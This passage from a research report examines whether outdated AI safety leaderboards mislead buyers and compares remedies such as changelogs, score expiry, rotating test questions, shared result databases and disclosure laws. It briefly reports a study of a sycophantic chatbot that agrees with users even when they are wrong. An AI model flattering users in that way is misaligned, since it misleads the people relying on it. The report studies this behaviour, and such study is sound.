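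None of the three gives figures in these documents for how many customers changed their choice because of a ranking. The launches show that large companies expect buyers to want safety rankings, but not that buyers follow them.

### Public purchasing

Some of the best evidence on public purchasing comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. It asks AI vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about how their system works, what data it uses and how well it performs. More than 300 public organisations use the form. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine vendors and ten public-sector staff.

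Twenty-one of the 39 FactSheets contained no performance results. Eighteen of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. None of the results that vendors did report came from a publicly available dataset, so an agency couldn't compare them with a public leaderboard. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", and another reported that its product cut the time for writing reports by 70 to 90%, which doesn't measure errors or safety.

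Vendors often treated the FactSheet as marketing, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. Some agency staff didn't want technical detail. Others wanted it, but agencies may lack the expertise to judge it, and Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often relied on general security certificates instead. The researchers concluded that the form works best as the start of a conversation with the vendor.

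These agencies were mostly buying finished products, such as tools for processing building permits. If such a product uses a language model, the vendor has usually chosen the model. A stale ranking could therefore affect the agency through the vendor's choice, even if nobody at the agency had looked at a leaderboard. The effect would probably not show up in the FactSheets, because most of them include little about testing.

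The City of Amsterdam chose to run its own tests. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, interviewed 18 of the city's data scientists, managers, policymakers and product owners. Even technically skilled staff found existing leaderboards hard to use and didn't know what scores on well-known benchmarks meant. They also predicted that raw scores would tempt them to pick the top model, even when another was just as good in practice and better in other respects.

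Amsterdam built its own comparison of more than 30 models in Dutch, covering factual accuracy, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. It replaced raw quality scores with ratings from 1 to 5, which should discourage people from choosing a model because of a tiny difference in score. The advisory board gave lower priority to how models handle violent or harmful language, so even an up-to-date leaderboard would have been of limited use to the city if it mainly measured refusals.

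The city runs its own tests, but its results still go out of date. Samson and colleagues published their paper in August 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, but the newest OpenAI model among the ten they show is GPT-5. The full comparison has more models and may include newer ones. Still, a city government has to keep retesting, just as a leaderboard operator does, and it has other things to fund.

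These two studies cover US state and local agencies and one Dutch city. National governments in the US, the UK and the EU may have different requirements for their own purchases. Kuehnert and colleagues mention that the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, but this requirement applies to the companies that provide the systems, not to buyers.

### Experiments on labels and ratings

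An experiment could test whether safety rankings influence choices by showing some buyers a current ranking, some an old one and some none, then comparing which models they pick. The closest experiments seem to be about other kinds of labels or ratings, and Sadeghi and colleagues leave controlled experiments on leaderboards to future work.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a study in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Everyone used the same model, but the banner above the chat differed. One group saw no banner, another saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI, a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw a different warning. The warnings changed how people perceived the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

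This suggests that safety information can change people's opinions without changing their behaviour. It is weak evidence about purchasing, because the participants couldn't switch to another chatbot. A buyer comparing ten models can act on a warning far more easily than someone already talking to one.

Ratings had a much larger effect in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), but that study tested AI agents shopping for consumer goods. In more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, a higher customer rating made 14 of the models 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product. When products had equal ratings, price mattered much more. The agents were more sensitive to ratings than people are.

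These results suggest that if companies let agents choose which AI model to use, an old safety grade could strongly affect the choice unless the agent checks the grade's date. The experiment did not test safety grades, old ratings or the choice of an AI model, so it doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

### From a stale ranking to a bad purchase

None of the studies and articles above traces a purchase to a stale ranking. For one to cause a bad purchase, six things would have to happen, and the evidence for them is uneven:

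1. The buyer consults a ranking. At least seven of the 19 practitioners in van der Maden and colleagues' study consulted benchmarks or leaderboards when choosing a model.
2. The ranking has no current result for a model the buyer is considering. This is common, as the counts of untested flagships show.
3. The buyer doesn't notice. No study here measured how often people check dates or model versions.
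4. The ranking changes the buyer's choice. Practitioners say they use scores to make shortlists and exclude models, but nobody compared their choices with what they would have picked otherwise.
5. A current ranking would have led to a better choice. Repeated tests show that the order can change considerably, though some companies have stayed near the top.
6. The difference matters in the finished product. Filters, instructions and the type of work can make a model's weakness harmless or more serious, and there is no direct evidence here on how often either happens.

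The risk that a stale ranking leads a buyer to a worse choice could be low even if each step along the way is fairly common. Suppose 40% of buyers consult a ranking, half of those rankings are stale for the models in question, half of the buyers using stale rankings don't notice, and one in five of those buyers chooses differently as a result. Stale rankings would then change 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2% of choices, and only some of those choices would be worse.

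At that rate, a study of 19 buyers would include 0.4 cases on average, even if the interviewers asked about them directly. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that stale rankings are harmless. Among 10,000 buyers, there would be 200 changed choices under the same assumptions.

The interviews offer good support for the claim that serious buyers run their own tests, and Amsterdam did so on a large scale. Such tests can catch a model whose old score is too high, provided they cover safety as well as usefulness.

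Testing helps much less when a model's old score is too low, because the buyer may have dropped the model before testing began. The same goes for a model missing from the ranking. Hardy and colleagues found that low scores were more decisive than high ones, and van der Maden and colleagues found that teams use leaderboards to narrow their options. If stale rankings do cause bad purchases, I suspect the usual mistake is overlooking a good model rather than buying a dangerous one.

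A buyer using the Winter 2025 AIR-Bench table in June 2026 might, for example, have excluded Z.ai, although the company's newer flagship model had come first on the same test. But that model did poorly on HELM Safety, so excluding the company may still have been right, even though the table was out of date.

Not every buyer can run good tests, either. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study of teams at Microsoft (26 interviews and 332 survey responses) in which only 36.3% had proper ways to evaluate their AI products. Smaller companies and local governments probably have fewer resources for this than Microsoft. They are also the most likely to welcome an offer like RiskRubric's, so they would be the most exposed if its grades became outdated.

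Even an up-to-date ranking can mislead buyers. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that the top score on a leaderboard is usually too high, because the winner tends to be both good and lucky. Suppose that five models each refuse 90% of harmful requests, and an operator tests each on 400 such requests. The standard error of each score is about 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will average about 91.7%. A buyer who picks the winner gets a model as safe as the other four, but expects it to be slightly safer than it is and may pay extra as a result.

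Microsoft could test whether its ranking changes what customers choose, because it knows when it updates a model's safety score and can count how many customers deploy that model before and after. If deployments rose or fell after an update while the model, its price and the competing models stayed the same, the new score would be the most likely cause.

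## Trials of ways to keep rankings current

The easiest way to make an old ranking less misleading is to show readers how old it is. Android Bench, Google's ranking of AI models by how well they write Android apps, does this better than most. A safety leaderboard could keep its records the same way.

### A public log of changes

Google's *Changelog* (2026) gives the date on which each model joined the board or moved to an archive. After the first release on 5 March, Google logged these changes:

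| Date in 2026 | Models added | Models archived |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 2 | 0 |
| 5 May | 2 | 0 |
| 9 June | 1 | 7 |
| 8 July | 8 | 6 |

Google added GPT-5.3 Codex in April and removed it in June, after 63 days. The log lists Claude Opus 4.6 among the archived models in both June and July, so Google either restored it in between without logging the change or made a mistake.

In July, Google also changed the software that runs the benchmark. It then retested all the models and kept their earlier scores in the archive, according to Google's *Evolving how LLMs are measured for Android*. This let readers compare old and new models under the same conditions, which they can't do with the Future of Life Institute's two sets of AIR-Bench scores.

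Google's *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) keeps dated copies of the whole table. The copy for 11 November has 17 models, including Muse Wonder, which Meta had released 30 days earlier. None of the five safety leaderboards compared earlier in this report had a result for it eight weeks after its release.

The copy has no model from xAI, and the reason isn't in the log, which covers only models that Google added or removed. Readers can use a log to spot old versions, but it does little about missing models unless the operator also lists the models it decided not to test.

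The date on a table can also differ from the dates of the tests it reports. GPT-6 Astra had exactly the same pass rate, running time and cost in November as in the copy Google dated 17 September, so Google evidently carried the result forward. This is reasonable if neither the model nor the test has changed, but each row should then show its own test date.

Keeping a log costs almost nothing compared with running the tests. One full run cost from $5 for GPT-6 Luna to $1,575 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and about $5,900 in total for all 17 models. Google runs each task five times, so if a full run means one pass through the tasks, the November table cost about $29,000.

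### Expiry dates and warnings

A log helps only the readers who open it, whereas an expiry date would appear next to the score. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, suggest going further and reducing old scores automatically. They mention logistic decay, which in its usual form multiplies a score by

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*k*(*t* − *h*)))

where *t* is the age of the result in days, *h* is the age at which it loses half its value, and *k* sets how suddenly it drops. With *h* = 180 and *k* = 0.03, a safety score of 0.90 would count as 0.89 after 30 days, 0.45 after 180 days and almost nothing after a year.

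If a leaderboard lowers safety scores as they age, a reader could take the lower number to mean that the model had become dangerous. An open-weight model with a year-old score has the same weights as before, though attackers may have found new ways to break it. Lowering old scores would also favour developers that release models often. A warning with the test date seems better, because it leaves the measured score unchanged.

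MLCommons already requires an "obsolete" label on results from retired versions of AILuminate, but other operators may not label theirs. The EvalEval Coalition, a multi-institution research group that works on how AI test results are reported, has built a system for describing benchmarks and their results. One field records whether a model or benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody had filled it in for any of the 635 benchmarks in the collection. The field was new and voluntary, so this doesn't prove that operators object to it.

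Software could instead grey out a result after, say, six months unless somebody renewed it. This would take a few hours to program and would keep working after the operator stopped updating the leaderboard. If Stanford had set it up before freezing HELM Safety, the whole board would be grey by now. However, it wouldn't add missing models, and a fixed period would be too long for some models and too short for others.

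### New questions and comparable scores

Google replaced the tasks in Android Bench because the leading models were passing about 90% of them. Google says version 2.0 has 30 much larger tasks, some of which would take a developer weeks. The company keeps these tasks private so that models can't memorise the solutions.

The new version shows how replacing a test can break comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.5 in July, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 22.7 in November. Anyone who missed the version change would think the model had become far worse. The tasks are also so expensive that there are few of them, which makes the scores imprecise. The leader's pass rate of 40% has a margin from 24% to 56%, which overlaps with the margins of ten of the other 16 models.

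Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing questions gradually. In their design for PeerBench, which exists as a prototype, a network of contributors writes secret questions and reviews one another's work. Each round, the operator retires a fixed share of the questions and publishes them for inspection. If a test has 400 questions and the operator replaces the oldest 80 each round, two neighbouring rounds share 320 questions, enough for a fair comparison, but none of the original questions remain after five rounds. Comparisons between more distant rounds have to go through the rounds in between, and errors can build up.

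An operator can also keep some models fixed while the questions change. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and called for long-running panels with locked versions. If an operator re-ran five old models whenever it tested new ones, a sudden drop in all five scores would suggest that the test had become harder, as F5's probably did in June 2026. Open-weight models suit this best, because developers can withdraw closed ones. But the operator would have to run eight models to test three new ones.

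More frequent testing gives developers of closed models more chances to log the test questions, so Scale AI restricted repeat entries. PeerBench would run models in a sealed environment. This works for downloadable models, but testing closed models this way requires their developers to cooperate.

PeerBench would charge developers for computing, which would reduce the operator's costs but let developers decide when their models are tested. Wohnig and colleagues criticise an existing benchmark, LiveBench, for relying on its creators' goodwill. Their own design spreads the work over more people but still needs them to keep writing good questions.

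### A dashboard for the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter gives priority to four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, turned these four risks into a public ranking called the Systemic Risk Index, which works as follows:

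1. The researchers choose 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks, including HarmBench, and assign each benchmark to one of the four risks.
2. The software asks each model the original questions. These results don't count towards the score, because models may have seen the questions in training.
3. It asks them again in four altered forms: reworded, in a more formal or casual style, with a different framing, and with a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider.
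4. Another model, Hermes 4 70B, places each request in an invented workplace, with instructions, documents and some pressure to finish the task.
5. The software marks the replies against an answer key where one exists. Otherwise Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna mark them independently.
6. The dashboard combines the marks into scores from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and letter grades from F- to A+.

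Steps 3 and 4 take few resources and keep old tests useful for longer, but they don't always work. A human rater compared 96 altered requests with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. Only 67% of the manipulation requests did, so a model's score on manipulation may change because it faced a different question.

Readers can choose between two ways of combining the results. The average view takes the mean of the scores on the altered questions and the workplace scenarios. For Claude Sonnet 5 this is (84.99 + 90.70) ÷ 2 = 87.85. The worst-case view averages the lowest mark for each question, which gives Sonnet 5 73.09. All 18 models scored between 14 and 37 points lower under the worst-case view, and some changed places in the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B narrowly beat Gemma 4 31B on average (72.42 to 72.35) but was far behind in the worst case (35.83 to 50.28).

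The company scores match a plain average of the four risks, each of which is a plain average of its benchmarks. This gives the benchmarks very unequal weights. Loss of control has only one benchmark, a set of forced-choice questions on topics like whether the model wants power, and it makes up a quarter of the overall score. Manipulation has eleven entries, each worth about 2%.

A slider lets readers take a model's capability into account, since a very capable model can do more damage:

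score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's score on Artificial Analysis's capability index, and *w* is the weight the reader chooses. A model with *s* = 80 and *c* = 60 leads a model with *s* = 60 and *c* = 20 by 80 to 60 at *w* = 0, but trails it by 57 to 69 at *w* = 0.5. The combined score can also change without any new safety test, because Artificial Analysis revises its index.

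The software retries failed connections, and the average includes only the conditions that received a score, so a missing reply doesn't count as a failure. This is fair if a technical fault caused the gap. But the worst-case view uses the lowest score on each question, so a missing score can raise a model's result but never lower it, provided the question still has at least one score. The dashboard is meant to show readers what is missing, but only 12 of 21 survey respondents agreed that they could tell a missing result from a poor one.

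The index's main weakness is its coverage. Its 18 models come from nine developers but include no Claude Opus or Claude Fable model. Anthropic's leading grade of B+ comes from Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. The index includes two Llama models from Meta but none of Meta's newer Muse models, and no models from Moonshot. It covers none of the six flagship models of early December 2026.

The price of running the models probably isn't the main reason. If every question runs in all six forms, a new model has to give 7,128 answers. At the prices assumed earlier for AIR-Bench, this would cost roughly $100, or perhaps $1,000 for an expensive flagship model. Emmerson and colleagues have published their code and data so that others can extend the index, but someone still has to do the work. The group's earlier ranking, on EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026), has 17 models and is marked as last updated in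 the first quarter of 2026.

### Automatic testing at release

Software already handles most of these steps, so starting them automatically would be fairly easy. A script could check each developer's list of models every hour, run the tests on any new model and publish the scores the same day. None of the operators described so far has documented such a system for a safety leaderboard, so there are no results to judge it by.

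Automatic testing would help most with models that are missing only because nobody got round to testing them. It wouldn't help with models like Muse Spark, which had no public interface at launch. It would also need a spending limit, since a few expensive agent tests could use up a small operator's budget.

Errors are a bigger worry. A script would have published Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of zero on BBQ within hours, and other websites might have copied it before anyone looked into it. Holding back unusual scores until a person has checked them would solve much of this problem, though it would take some staff time and cause a short delay.

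### Shared records of results

Several evaluators may each have tested a few of the models that a leaderboard lacks, but they store their results in incompatible formats. The EvalEval Coalition launched a common format in February 2026. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a record with fields for who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, the score, and whether a higher score is better. Evaluators can also attach the individual questions and answers. Software converts results from three common test harnesses, including HELM, to this format.

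Nobody can alter a record once the project has accepted it. Contributors must publish a correction or retraction instead, so readers can still see the earlier score. When two evaluators disagree, the database keeps both results. For example, one Llama model has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because the evaluators used different software.

A database like this could partly replace a frozen leaderboard. Volunteers who run HELM Safety's tests on new models could publish their scores there, with a label showing who ran the tests. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to make a score also appear on the model's page. OpenEval, a separate archive, stores more than 8 million individual responses with dates.

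By 4 May 2026 the coalition's database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. That covers about 0.4% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, though many of those pairs would make no sense. Batzner and colleagues estimate that re-running the tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so sharing results can save a lot of money. Sharing also supplies the data needed to estimate missing scores by joint scaling.

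Pooling can't supply results that nobody has measured, however, and evaluators tend to test the same popular models. Five companies account for 23 of the 24 systems with the most results. Independent checks are also rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs in their collection had a result reported by only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

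Missing details make such differences hard to explain. Reuel and colleagues found that 93.9% of the results they examined did not report temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. But full records can reveal mistakes. When Batzner's team re-ran three models on 14 HELM tests, they found some of the official zeros came from empty replies, while the same models gave real answers in the new run. Similar records for Gemini 3.1 Pro might show whether its zero on BBQ was a fault.

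### Funding and successors

Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good, because everyone needs it but no single organisation gains enough to build it alone. This is a good argument for public money or a fund with many contributors. Adding 50 models a year to a simple question-and-answer board would cost about $87,000 annually, based on the earlier hypothetical figures of $149 for computing and $1,600 for staff time per model. Developing new tests would add to that total, and agent tests would cost far more.

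California's SB 53 calls for a public computing cluster, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The cluster could help leaderboard operators run expensive tests if they were allowed to use it, but free computing would cover only a small part of the cost of keeping rankings current. Operators would still have to pay engineers for work such as finding out why a score is zero.

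The main objection to pooled funding is that AI developers would probably contribute to it. If many did, no single company could end a leaderboard over a bad score, but together they could still press for easier tests. Public funding avoids this conflict, though a new government may cut it.

A succession plan costs much less. Solanke argues that maintenance should count as part of a benchmark's quality. An operator could name a successor at launch and agree to hand over the code, the private questions, the web address and the right to use the leaderboard's name. If no successor came forward, the site would automatically post a closing notice.

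Stanford's ban on claiming its endorsement makes it harder for someone else to take over HELM, but the ban is understandable because a careless successor could damage Stanford's reputation. Giving a successor the private questions also gives more people a chance to leak them. No safety leaderboard in the case histories changed hands under a succession plan, so how well one would work is unknown.

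### Access and legal protection for testers

The EU's code partly guarantees outside evaluators access to models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers that sign it must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They must also give these evaluators adequate access, for instance to a model's internal workings and to versions with the fewest safeguards, which is far more than ordinary customers get.

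The Code of Practice's requirement for outside evaluation doesn't do much for leaderboards. The evaluators work under strict confidentiality rules, and a developer can go without them if it can't find any after reasonable efforts. A developer can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that whether a model qualifies depends partly on comparable benchmark results. Saturated tests could make this exemption too easy to get.

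A legal safe harbour would protect people who test models without an invitation. Developers would promise, or a law would guarantee, that nobody who follows published rules will be sued or lose their account for sending harmful test requests. This would remove a real risk for small operators, but there is little evidence that bans have kept models off leaderboards. Developers would also have to check who is a genuine researcher, since criminals could claim to be testing too. A safe harbour would be more useful if developers also had to sell access to safety testers on the same terms as to other customers, including the right to publish scores.

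### Disclosure laws

Laws can reach developers that ignore surveys and requests. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the developers of the most capable models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share most of their definitions and thresholds. The table compares these laws with the EU's code.

| Rules | Date | Main duties | Outside check | Scores on a common public test |
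|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | No audit | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Much the same as California's | No audit | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Much the same as California's | Annual independent audit | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Risk assessment and documentation | Outside evaluators, with exemptions | Not required |

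Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* is the main source for the dates and duties of the American laws. None of the four sets of rules would fill an empty row in a leaderboard, because developers can comply using tests they choose themselves, and the results needn't be comparable with anyone else's. The AI Act requires evaluations of models with systemic risk but, as Emmerson and colleagues point out, doesn't specify which evaluations.

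Illinois comes closest to an independent check, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors there will examine whether a company follows its own standards. A company with modest standards could pass while one with strict standards failed. The law firm Akerman makes a related criticism, describing transparency rules as "buyer beware" because they leave the public to judge what companies disclose.

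The laws still produce information that rankings of companies can use. The Future of Life Institute grades developers partly on their safety frameworks, and will have more of these to compare. Audits may also show whether companies keep their promises. But smaller developers are largely exempt from these duties. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

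A law could require every large developer to have a named test run on each new flagship model within, say, 30 days, and to publish the score with the exact version and date. This would address missing models, outdated versions and lack of access, and developers could pay for it. But developers might train their models to pass that particular test, and legislators might take years to replace it. Letting a technical body choose the test and change it every few months would reduce the problem, but that body would need the steady funding and staff that most leaderboards lack.
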